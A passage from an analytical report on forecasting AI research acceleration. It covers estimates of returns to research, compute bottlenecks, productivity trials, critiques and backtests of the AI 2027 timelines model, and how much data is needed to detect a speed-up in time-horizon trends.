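The formula for r holds only if algorithmic progress has been steady, which economists call balanced growth. When progress is speeding up, λg_E exceeds βg_A, so g_A/g_E underestimates r. This could happen at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, a continuous growth rate of 9.2 a year. If compute for coding agents made up just 5 per cent of research spending and the rest still grew threefold a year, total effort would be growing 4.5-fold a year. If algorithmic growth had not yet had time to respond, dividing it by this new rate of effort growth would give an estimate of 0.73 for r, even if the true value were 1.

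Weighting inputs by their share of spending assumes that companies minimise costs, so that an extra dollar brings the same gain whether it goes to staff, experiments or AI researchers. In practice, companies may be unable to buy as many chips as they want, or may buy them now for use in two years. The shares would then reflect what companies can get and what they expect, as well as what each input contributes. This doesn't affect the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues only because they assume that staff and chips grow at the same rate, which makes the weights irrelevant. The weights would matter if the estimate included compute for coding agents, which is growing rapidly.

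The assumption that algorithms work like extra compute is more open to doubt. It treats algorithmic progress as scale-free, meaning that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that past progress favoured large training runs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small gains at low compute.

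Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. In the scale-free model, capability is A·T, where T is training compute. In the scale-biased model, it is min(A, T)·T, so improving algorithms beyond the level the available compute can exploit adds nothing. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000 in either model. Doubling A alone raises it to 20,000 in the scale-free model but leaves it at 10,000 in the scale-biased one. Doubling T as well gives 40,000 in both. Developers who always increased A and T together would see the same growth under either model, and could tell which is right only by pausing their chip purchases. In the scale-biased model, w is zero at fixed compute, so feedback through algorithms cannot sustain itself, whatever the values of r and u.

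However, developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they had ever more chips and no reason to look for anything else. With a fixed stock of chips, they or their AI systems might search for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. The historical bias toward large runs would then reflect past incentives rather than a property of algorithms. Either explanation is hard to rule out while all the leading companies keep adding compute.

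Another weakness is that the 9 per cent figure for u is an average over 16 ECI points, whereas the condition depends on how much the next point adds to research effort. If the first 8 points had brought no benefit and the last 8 had brought the full fourfold gain, the recent value would be 17 per cent, above the threshold of 15. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value to be rising, and Anthropic's comparison of research decisions provides some evidence for this. Claude models from 2025 did better than the human researchers in 50 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview did better in 64 per cent. The calibration is therefore a better guide to the past year and a half as a whole than to the present month.

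Finally, this verdict assumes fixed compute, as the definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires. The paper also models a loop in which better AI raises revenue, which pays for more chips, but leaves estimating it to future work. With r = 1, w = 6.5, u = 9 per cent and chips making up two thirds of research effort, this loop accelerates if each ECI point raises a company's chip budget by about 4 per cent. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, or 7 per cent per ECI point. But much of that growth may come from existing systems reaching more customers, and investors rather than customers pay for most of the chips. The ECI has also risen at a steady pace since late 2024, which is evidence against an acceleration already under way. Still, a feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration with a fixed stock of chips might sustain it once revenue from better AI buys more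 chips.

### Published estimates of the return to research

Other researchers have estimated r from longer records of progress in particular fields. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods. Cunningham and colleagues count it among the studies that find no self-sustaining acceleration in software when human research effort stays constant. In the Jones model, that finding implies only that β is above zero, so it does not settle whether r exceeds 1.

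Most of the recent debate relies on Ho and Whitfill's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they measured output by training efficiency and research labour by the number of different authors who had published in the field. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Their λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 are averages over the three fields, and Li and colleagues use these values to calculate an r of 1.386.

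The uncertainty is large, which the average of 1.386 does not show. The 90 per cent intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1. Li and colleagues use the first interval to illustrate the effects of uncertainty about r, but it applies to one field and not to the average. Chan and colleagues give no interval for the average.

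Li and colleagues fit a log-normal distribution to that interval and calculate a 74 per cent probability that r is above 1. The same method gives 51 per cent for the field with the widest interval and 97 per cent for the field with the highest. The log-normal fits the widest interval poorly, with a median of 1.01 that is below all three central estimates.

If r is only slightly above 1, acceleration is slow. Li and colleagues calculate that, if r is above 1, the median time from full automation to the model's singularity is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The mean is infinite because values of r just above 1 imply extremely long waits. A single date based on the central estimates hides the possibility of a long wait.

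If r is 1.386, the calibration's threshold for u falls from 15 to 11 per cent, which is still above 9 per cent. If r is 1.9, the top of the central estimates, the threshold falls to 8 per cent and the conclusion changes. The conclusion changes at an r of about 1.78. However, using these values of r in the calibration mixes two definitions of research effort, because Ho and Whitfill's figures count only people and Cunningham and colleagues' also count chips. If growing compute contributed to past progress, an estimate based only on author counts is too high because it attributes compute's contribution to people.

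Chan and colleagues list further reasons why the true r could differ from the estimates. The records come from years when training compute was growing fast, so some apparent gains in software may have depended on the extra compute, which would make the estimates too high. Other factors would make them too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training and better software for using tools. They also count a more capable system only as more researchers, although even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one exceptional one.

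Leaving neighbouring fields out of the author count can make the estimate of r too high or too low, depending on whether the number of people in them grew faster or more slowly than the number counted. For example, suppose efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1 a year (a factor of 2.7) and the number of counted authors grew at 0.8 (a factor of 2.2). The estimated r would be 1.25. If including a neighbouring field raised the growth rate of the author count to 1.1 (a factor of 3), r would be 0.91, which is below 1 instead of above it.

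The model also may not hold at the speed of an intelligence explosion. Economists have checked it against growth of a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would involve rates many times higher and a research workforce far larger than any in the record. Some problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers are available.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

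Full automation would multiply research labour without adding any chips for experiments. How much that helps depends on how well labour can replace compute. A common way to express this is the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) formula, here with equal weights for labour L and compute K:

E = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is positive, labour and compute can largely replace each other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes √(L·K), and adding labour still increases research effort, but less than proportionally. If ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits research effort however much labour is added. The table shows the factor by which research effort would increase with more researchers and the same chips.

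| ρ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 96 | no limit |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A small change in ρ makes little difference to the effect of a tenfold increase in labour, but far more to that of a thousandfold increase. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is −1, the pace of progress could at most double. The post also quotes Epoch AI's assessment that there is no good estimate of ρ.

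In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate ρ, which measures how easily compute can replace researchers, from changes in their relative price. Suppose chips become 10 per cent cheaper compared with staff. A company that minimises costs would buy about 9 per cent more chips per researcher if ρ is −0.2, and about 14 per cent more if ρ is 0.2. This difference is hard to detect because it is small and companies publish little detail about their research wages or spending on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

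Better data would not fully settle the estimate, because it is unclear what to count as compute. A fixed stock of chips supports as many useful experiments as before if researchers can learn what they need from small ones. But if they have to test ideas near the scale of the largest training runs, and those runs grow fourfold a year, the same chips support only a quarter as many after one year. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs. More efficient algorithms don't remove this obstacle, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also let the largest runs achieve more with the same chips.

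Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude. If compute and research labor were strong complements (ρ far below zero), one of them should have become a hard bottleneck by now, and neither seems to have. This argument is much weaker if only near-frontier experiments count, because the number of those per researcher has changed much less.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the randomised experiments that Ho and Whitfill call for. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both would bring a far larger gain than the product of the separate gains, the inputs are complements. Managers' guesses are weak evidence, but hardly any better evidence is currently available.

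One experiment suggests that returns to AI labour diminish rapidly. In a METR study published in July 2026, Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their progress with that of human contributors. Each 1 per cent speed-up by human contributors cost roughly $2,500. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending more on agents of that kind would therefore have added little research effort. The agents' result comes from a single run on one narrow task, and better agents may get further before they stall.

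### Surveys and trials of AI's help to researchers

The estimate of u depends on self-reported productivity gains, which vary widely. METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Spread over the same 16 ECI points, those gains imply a u of 2 to 4 per cent and a product r·u·w of 0.14 to 0.28. Anthropic also reports that the lines of code its engineers merge per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Even if every line were as valuable as before, u would be about 13 per cent, still below the threshold.

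A 2025 METR trial gives good reason to distrust self-reports. Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether AI tools were allowed on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite this trial to support their assumption that AI brought no clear benefit in early 2025. If AI slowed Anthropic's engineers at that time, the later gain was larger than fourfold and u would be 10 per cent instead of 9.

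Part of the gap between surveys and trials arises because people misjudge time. Waiting for an AI system takes less effort than writing code, so an hour spent waiting may feel shorter. But the two methods also measure different things. Someone who reports a fourfold gain may be thinking only of the tasks they use AI for. If those tasks once took half the working day and now take a quarter as long, the whole day's work takes 62.5 per cent as long as before, a 1.6-fold gain. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra chart or a prototype. This raises their output, but the added work is usually worth less than the work they would have done anyway.

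Randomised trials avoid the problem of misjudged time because researchers record how long each task takes and assign the AI tools at random. But the developers in METR's trial used the tools of early 2025 and knew their code unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute. A trial with a fixed list of tasks also misses projects that people attempt only because AI has made them feasible. As the tools improve, developers may refuse to do certain tasks without them, and if AI helps most with those tasks, leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small. The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence about research in 2026, although it is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

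Neither method measures u directly, because both compare AI with no AI, whereas the condition for acceleration concerns the gain from a somewhat better system. A more suitable trial would randomly assign researchers an older or a newer model. If the models were 8 ECI points apart, roughly half a year of progress, research effort would have to be 3.4 times as high with the newer model to meet the threshold of 15 per cent per point. Developers could run such a trial on their own staff, and a difference of that size would be easy to detect.

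## Checking forecast models that rest partly on judgement

Forecasting the year in which AI systems take over AI research requires some numbers that no one has measured. Forecasters estimate these numbers themselves, combine them with measured data, and run simulations. Such a model can match the past and still give the wrong year, because the most important estimates often describe a stage of AI development that has not begun.

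The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published its models and its mistakes in unusual detail. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over programming at the leading AI company early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. It also released the code for the timelines model behind the scenario and offered to pay people who found faults in it.

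### The inputs to the AI 2027 model

The model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions has five steps.

1. Start from METR's 80 per cent time horizon in early 2025, which was 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic a month and a half.
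3. Choose a growth curve. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of 40 to 45 per cent to an exponential, about the same to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and the remainder to slowing growth.
4. Allow for AI's help with research. A multiplier on software progress starts at about 1.1 and, with Lifland's values, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Progress from extra compute keeps its old pace, and the model averages the two.
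5. Add a few months for making the system fast and cheap, then repeat the calculation many times with values drawn at random from a range around each estimate.

METR measured the 15 minutes, and its data inform the 4.5 months. The forecasters chose the other numbers. The table shows how much two of their choices matter before accounting for AI's help with research. It counts a month as 167 working hours.

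| | Threshold of 1.5 months | Threshold of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Time if each doubling takes 10 per cent less than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

The choice of curve moves the date for Lifland's threshold by three years. An error in the measured starting point moves it far less. If the true starting horizon had been 7.5 minutes, the date would move by 4.5 months on the exponential curve and by one or two months on the accelerating curve.

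### A curve that has to reach infinity

The accelerating curve drew the sharpest criticism from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes (1 − α) times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take

T·(1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …) = T/α

With T = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This is the growth law with p = 1.15, since 2^(1−p) is then 0.9. The forecasters therefore built the singularity into the model when they chose α = 0.1, so running the simulation could not provide evidence for it. In the first version they also used a single fixed value of α, although the horizon would become infinite after 90 months with α = 0.05 and after 30 months with α = 0.15.

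The starting horizon does not appear in T/α. A Reddit user demonstrated this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is about 60 billion times shorter. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the forecasters argue that how quickly the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI systems already are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On their curve, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years to double it and 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This argument answers the nanosecond example but does not justify the choice of 10 per cent.

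They offer two arguments for the acceleration itself. The first is that an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if developers can build one with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The second is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, that carry over from one long task to another. Lengthening the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore take less additional progress than lengthening it from one minute to two.

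titotal doubts that this holds for language models, which learn from examples. There are many more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones, and a year-long project usually calls for someone with years of experience. He also fitted the accelerating curve and another upward-bending curve to METR's data. Each has three adjustable parameters, and they fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

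The two sides still disagree, and the forecasters now think they should have given the accelerating curve more than 45 per cent. They base this on the conceptual arguments and do not regard the recent speed-up in METR's series as strong evidence. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons that long, so even a perfect match with today's horizons would provide very little evidence about this part of the model.

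### Running the model backwards

In a backtest, a researcher runs a model over a past period and compares the result with what happened. The forecasters had not run one before they published. titotal ran their simulation backwards from 2025 and found that it put the research multiplier at about 0.6 in 2022. Taken literally, that figure means AI tools slowed research down that year, but Jurkovic had estimated that they made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster between 2022 and 2024.

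The cause was a programming error. Let s be the share of the way from early 2025 to the superhuman coder. The code used the first of these formulas, and Lifland had meant to use the second:

published: m = 1.1·(8.5/1.1)^s

intended: m = 1 + 0.1·75^s

Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, but halfway there the first gives 3.06 and the second 1.87. When s is negative, as it is for dates before 2025, only the first can fall below 1. Correcting the formula delays the median date by nine months. Together, the corrections proposed by titotal, another critic named Peter Johnson and the forecasters moved Lifland's median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent.

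The error had also made the exponential curve look better than it was. The exponential doubled too quickly to match METR's early data, but the faulty multiplier slowed down the simulated past and hid most of the mismatch. Its reasonable match with history therefore came from two mistakes that cancelled out in the past but not in the future. After the correction, the exponential fits the three earliest models worse and the accelerating curve fits better. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* attributes much of the accelerating curve's better fit to luck.

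An untargeted check, in which the model predicts a quantity that nobody used to set its parameters, is harder to pass by accident. The forecasters ran something close to an untargeted check when they tested the corrected formula. Before looking at its results for the past, they collected six people's estimates of how much past AI models had sped up research. They set the formula to match the six people's combined estimate of 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to give 8.5 after a further 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The formula's values for the older models then fell roughly within the uncertainty of the estimates.

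However, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo were two of the six, and nobody had measured any of the values. The check shows that the corrected formula, unlike the published one, agrees with what its makers believe about the past. A stronger check would be to set the parameters from time horizons alone and then predict the result of a randomised trial of programming speed.

The forecasters also made concessions in response to several other objections. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model, and a further error had distorted its curve. The forecasters claimed that the second, more complicated version of the model built on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. They had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores and estimated from it that AI would reach top human performance between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation did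 not use this curve. Instead, Lifland had entered a range from September 2025 to January 2031 by hand, and Jurkovic had entered one from August 2025 to November 2026. The forecasters agreed that their write-up had been unclear and dropped RE-Bench from their next model, but they defend adjusting a fitted curve by judgement when they have reason to think it is wrong.

They also reject the complaint that their model had too many parameters for the 11 data points METR had at the time. They say that if they left out a factor such as AI's help with research, they would have to adjust for it afterwards by intuition, and critics could not inspect that adjustment. This is a good argument for publishing such models, but 11 points are still too few to estimate the parameters.

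### Five years later, mostly without new data

The group's next model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, adds growth in staff, compute for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Its makers say that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. With Lifland's central values and accelerating horizons, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one forecasts it in December 2031.

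Of the five years between these dates, about two come from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, one from slower growth of compute and staff, and one from counting compute for experiments. The fifth comes from revised parameters, and new measurements of the time horizon account for only 0.6 years of that. Changes to the equations therefore moved the date much more than a year of new observations did.

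The assumption about what follows automation also changed. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new one, the ratio for improvements in research taste alone is 1.2, and doublings speed up in only 38 per cent of simulations. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take 17 months with the old ratio and 45 with the new, though growing compute makes the new model's full forecast somewhat faster. No AI company has yet automated its research, so the forecasters had to infer both ratios from evidence such as how much better top researchers are than average ones and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

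By August 2026 the group no longer wanted to rely mainly on time horizons. Its favourite measure in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simple forecast based on uplift assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today and expects that a company could do without human programmers once it reaches 20. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings.

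How long that takes depends on how one treats the data. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. The update lengthens this doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who think growth has been slower. The table gives the waiting time for each doubling time and for three estimates of today's uplift. The lowest estimate is close to the minimum he considers possible given a METR trial, and the highest comes from the staff survey.

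| Doubling time of the extra speed | Uplift now 1.04 | Uplift now 2 | Uplift now 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 3.5 months | 31 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 5 months | 44 months | 21 months | 13 months |

Kokotajlo's adjustments to the survey trend account for more than half of his 21 months. They may well be improvements, since employees probably overestimate their own gains, but the data did not determine them.

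He is more confident in his forecast because time horizons, uplift and revenue all lead to nearly the same date. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the parameters for each method without knowing the other methods' results. Kokotajlo guessed all of his parameters before seeing the dates, but the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he chose his uplift parameters.

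### Davidson's model and one wrong growth rate

Judgement can also make a forecast too slow. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model estimates how much effective compute it would take to automate research, then projects spending, chip prices and algorithms. It also accounts for partial automation speeding up further progress. Its median date for AI that transforms the economy was about 2040.

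A comment on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on this model and an earlier one by Ajeya Cotra. Both models were close on spending and on computing power per dollar, but they assumed algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, and the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, an old image-recognition system for which the easy improvements had already been made.

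According to the AI 2027 team, correcting the parameters brings Davidson's median forward to about 2030. Anyone who had checked the model only against spending and chip prices would have rated it highly, even though its date was off by a decade. The corrected date still depends on his estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating a fifth of research tasks to automating all of them, and that estimate can't be tested against spending or chip prices.

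### Grading the scenario's first year

A forward check compares predictions with events that happen after publication. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters checked 15 of their numerical predictions this way. They gave each a pace score, which is 1 if progress kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 if it was half as fast. They then combined the scores within categories such as compute, and then across categories. The result was 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace, depending on the method, or roughly 65 per cent.

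Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The group prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which it considers a less informative measure of progress than capabilities. It calculates new dates by stretching the scenario's timeline from April 2025 onwards. The table gives dates calculated in the same way for three of the scores.

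| Pace | Full automation of coding begins | Superintelligence | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the scenario | January 2027 | end of 2027 | 12 months |
| 84 per cent | May 2027 | July 2028 | 14 months |
| 65 per cent | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 months |
| 58 per cent | April 2028 | December 2029 | 21 months |

The last column shows the weakness of this method, which keeps the scenario's explosive final year in the new forecast and only slows it down, even though nothing that happened in 2025 is evidence for or against such a year.

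Some of the separate scores are also hard to interpret. The 80 per cent time horizon scores 1.04 against a typical run of the model and 0.66 against the faulty graph that the group shared. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025, and the best AI model reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast.

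The forecasters graded their estimate of AI's help with software research against their own later estimate. It scored low mainly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. They wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI tools slowed developers down, and the AI Futures Project now thinks its first estimate was too high. One of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that the revision concerns the level of the speed-up more than its rate of growth.

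In August 2026 the group raised its assessment to between 70 and 90 per cent and used 75 for its new dates. At that pace, AI systems would take over coding in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60 per cent. The rise from 65 to 75 does not show that progress sped up, because *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* left out older predictions. These included the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, one of which, for SWE-bench, had been a clear miss.

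### Forecasters who were too slow

For comparison, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed people who had no scenario to defend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the answers of the 421 respondents. The last column below gives the actual rise as a percentage of the rise the median respondent forecast, so values above 100 per cent mean that progress was faster than forecast.

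| | Value at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual rise relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |

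The first column is somewhat out of date. By the time some people answered, OpenAI's o3 had raised SWE-bench Verified to 71.7 per cent and FrontierMath to 24 per cent. The revenue figure also used an old number for OpenAI. From the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, revenue still grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple.

Although half of these respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, they underestimated progress on four of the five benchmarks, two of them only slightly, and greatly underestimated revenue. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. Epoch AI points to a separate study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) drastically underestimated how much AI could help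 non-experts with such work. Progress in the AI 2027 scenario was faster than actual progress over much the same period, so short-term forecasts can err in either direction.

Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast slightly more accurately than those who expected them by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to distinguish between people with very different views of the next decade.

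### Why a good first year does not test the acceleration

The AI 2027 model shows why. Suppose, as in the forecasters' central case, that reaching a superhuman coder requires 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. If AI's multiplier on software progress stayed at 1.1, this would take 57 months. If the multiplier rose to 8.5 along the corrected formula, it would take 39 months, so the strengthening feedback brings the date forward by a year and a half.

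For the nine months from April to December 2025, the first version gives 9.45 months of progress and the second gives 9.65. That is a difference of 2 per cent, whereas the group's own grades average anywhere from 58 to 84 per cent, depending on the method of averaging. Checking the 2025 predictions could expose errors in the forecast of revenue, compute or benchmark scores, but could not show whether the feedback was growing. Even after two years, the versions would differ by only 10 per cent.

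Measuring the multiplier itself would distinguish the two versions sooner. In the scenario, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, far above 1.1, and repeated trials inside AI companies could detect a rise of that size. Even a measured multiplier of 1.9 would not show whether progress explodes or fades after people stop doing the research, because that depends on the ratio between successive doublings. The AI Futures Project itself expects that at the end of 2026 it will still be hard to say with confidence whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

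## How much data is needed to detect acceleration

The growing feedback in the AI 2027 model makes too little difference in the first nine months to detect with any available measurement. Larger accelerations are easier to detect, and a researcher can calculate beforehand how large an acceleration must be for a test to detect it. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size, if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power, which means missing one in five real effects of that size.

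### What two years of models can reveal

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the time horizon is growing faster this year than last year. A simple test fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon in each year and compares the two slopes. With n evenly spaced models over T years, the standard error of a slope is approximately

SE = σ√12/(T√n)

where σ is the typical distance between a measured horizon and the true trend. The factor √12 comes from the spread of the dates, whose standard deviation is T/√12.

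If σ is half a doubling, a typical reading is about 40 per cent too high or 30 per cent too low. METR's confidence intervals for single models suggest errors of about this size, but the value of σ is still an assumption, because models may also scatter around the trend for other reasons. Under this assumption, with eight models a year, each slope has a standard error of 0.5 × 3.46/√8 = 0.61 doublings a year. The difference between two slopes has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.87.

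At the 5 per cent level, the researcher reports a change if the slopes differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.7 doublings a year. The test would detect a true change of that size only half the time. It reaches 80 per cent power when the true change is 2.8 standard errors, or 2.4 doublings a year.

METR's trend since 2023 is one doubling every 131 days, or 2.8 doublings a year. The test would reliably detect an acceleration only if growth rose to at least 5.2 doublings a year, nearly twice that pace, so a null result would not rule out a smaller increase. The table shows the test's power to detect other changes and how long the researcher would have to collect data to reach 80 per cent power.

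| Rise in pace | Power with one year before the change and one after | Years needed on each side for 80 per cent power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 6 per cent | 4.2 |
| 25 per cent | 13 per cent | 2.3 |
| 50 per cent | 37 per cent | 1.4 |
| 100 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.9 |

The test detects a 10 per cent rise only 6 per cent of the time. It has a false positive rate of 5 per cent, so it is close to useless for a rise of that size.

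Collecting data for longer helps more than having more models. Doubling the length of both periods makes the standard error 2.8 times smaller if developers keep releasing eight models a year, whereas doubling the number of models released each year makes it only 1.4 times smaller. But in the Burtsev example, where the pace of progress rises by 8 per cent a year, the test would need almost five years of data in total. By then the horizon would have doubled about 16 times, from one hour to more than 30 working years, and nobody has tasks long enough to measure that.

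A long record of the old trend also helps, up to a point. If the researcher knew the old slope exactly, the smallest detectable change would fall from 2.4 to 1.7 doublings a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends measuring the baseline over a fixed period. A baseline that moved forward with the data would rise during a steady acceleration, so the researcher might never find a break, even if the pace had increased a great deal.

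The same paper quotes a threshold from Anthropic that includes progress at twice the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The two-year test would detect a doubling with 90 per cent power, but only after a year at the new pace. In that year, AI would have made as much progress as in two years at the old pace.

### Errors that neighbouring models share

The formula assumes independent errors, but METR's errors are partly shared. METR estimates every horizon from the same 228 tasks, which belong to 79 families, and tasks within a family tend to be hard or easy for the same models. The human completion times are also uncertain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR used an expert's estimate for the 29 per cent of tasks that had no valid measurement.

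An error that shifts all horizons alike leaves the slopes unchanged. But if the human times are too low only for tasks of around four hours, the measured horizons of all models near four hours will also be too low. This bends the curve, which can look like a change in the pace of growth.

If the errors of successive models have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each additional model between them, the detectable change rises from 2.4 to 3.4 doublings a year, which is more than the baseline pace. A researcher who ignored the correlation would report a change in 16 per cent of cases where there was none, instead of 5 per cent. Jafari and colleagues use a standard correction, the Newey–West method, which estimates the correlation from the data, but sixteen models are too few to estimate it well.

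Many analyses also keep only the models that set a new record, as Epoch AI did with the ECI. If this removes half of the eight models a year and the noise stays the same, the detectable change is again 3.4 doublings a year. The remaining errors are less likely to cancel out, because a model whose score is too high by chance is more likely to set a record. At 2.8 doublings and eight models a year, each model is on average 0.35 doublings ahead of the last. If one reading is a full doubling too high, the next two models fall short of the record even if their readings are perfectly accurate, so the series shows a jump followed by more than four months without progress.

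### Estimating the exponent takes more data

Instead of comparing two slopes, a researcher could estimate the feedback exponent p and test whether it exceeds 1. Jafari and colleagues give the approximate number of observations this takes:

m = (z₁ + z₂)²·σ²/(δ²·τ²)

Here δ is p − 1, τ is the standard deviation of log I over the window, and σ is the standard deviation of the scatter in log I′ around the fitted line. For a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.84.

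If capability quadruples during the window, τ is about 0.4. Suppose σ is 0.5, so that a typical growth rate is 65 per cent too high or 40 per cent too low. Detecting an exponent of 1.5 then takes 39 independent observations, and detecting one of 1.1 takes about 970. Correlated observations provide less information, so the researcher would need more of them.

The time-horizon series is too noisy for this method. The average gain from one model to the next is 0.35 doublings, but the difference between two readings has an error of 0.71 doublings. Measured growth would therefore be negative, and unusable, in about 31 per cent of steps. Smoothing the series would reduce the noise but leave fewer independent observations.

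### Alarms that go off early

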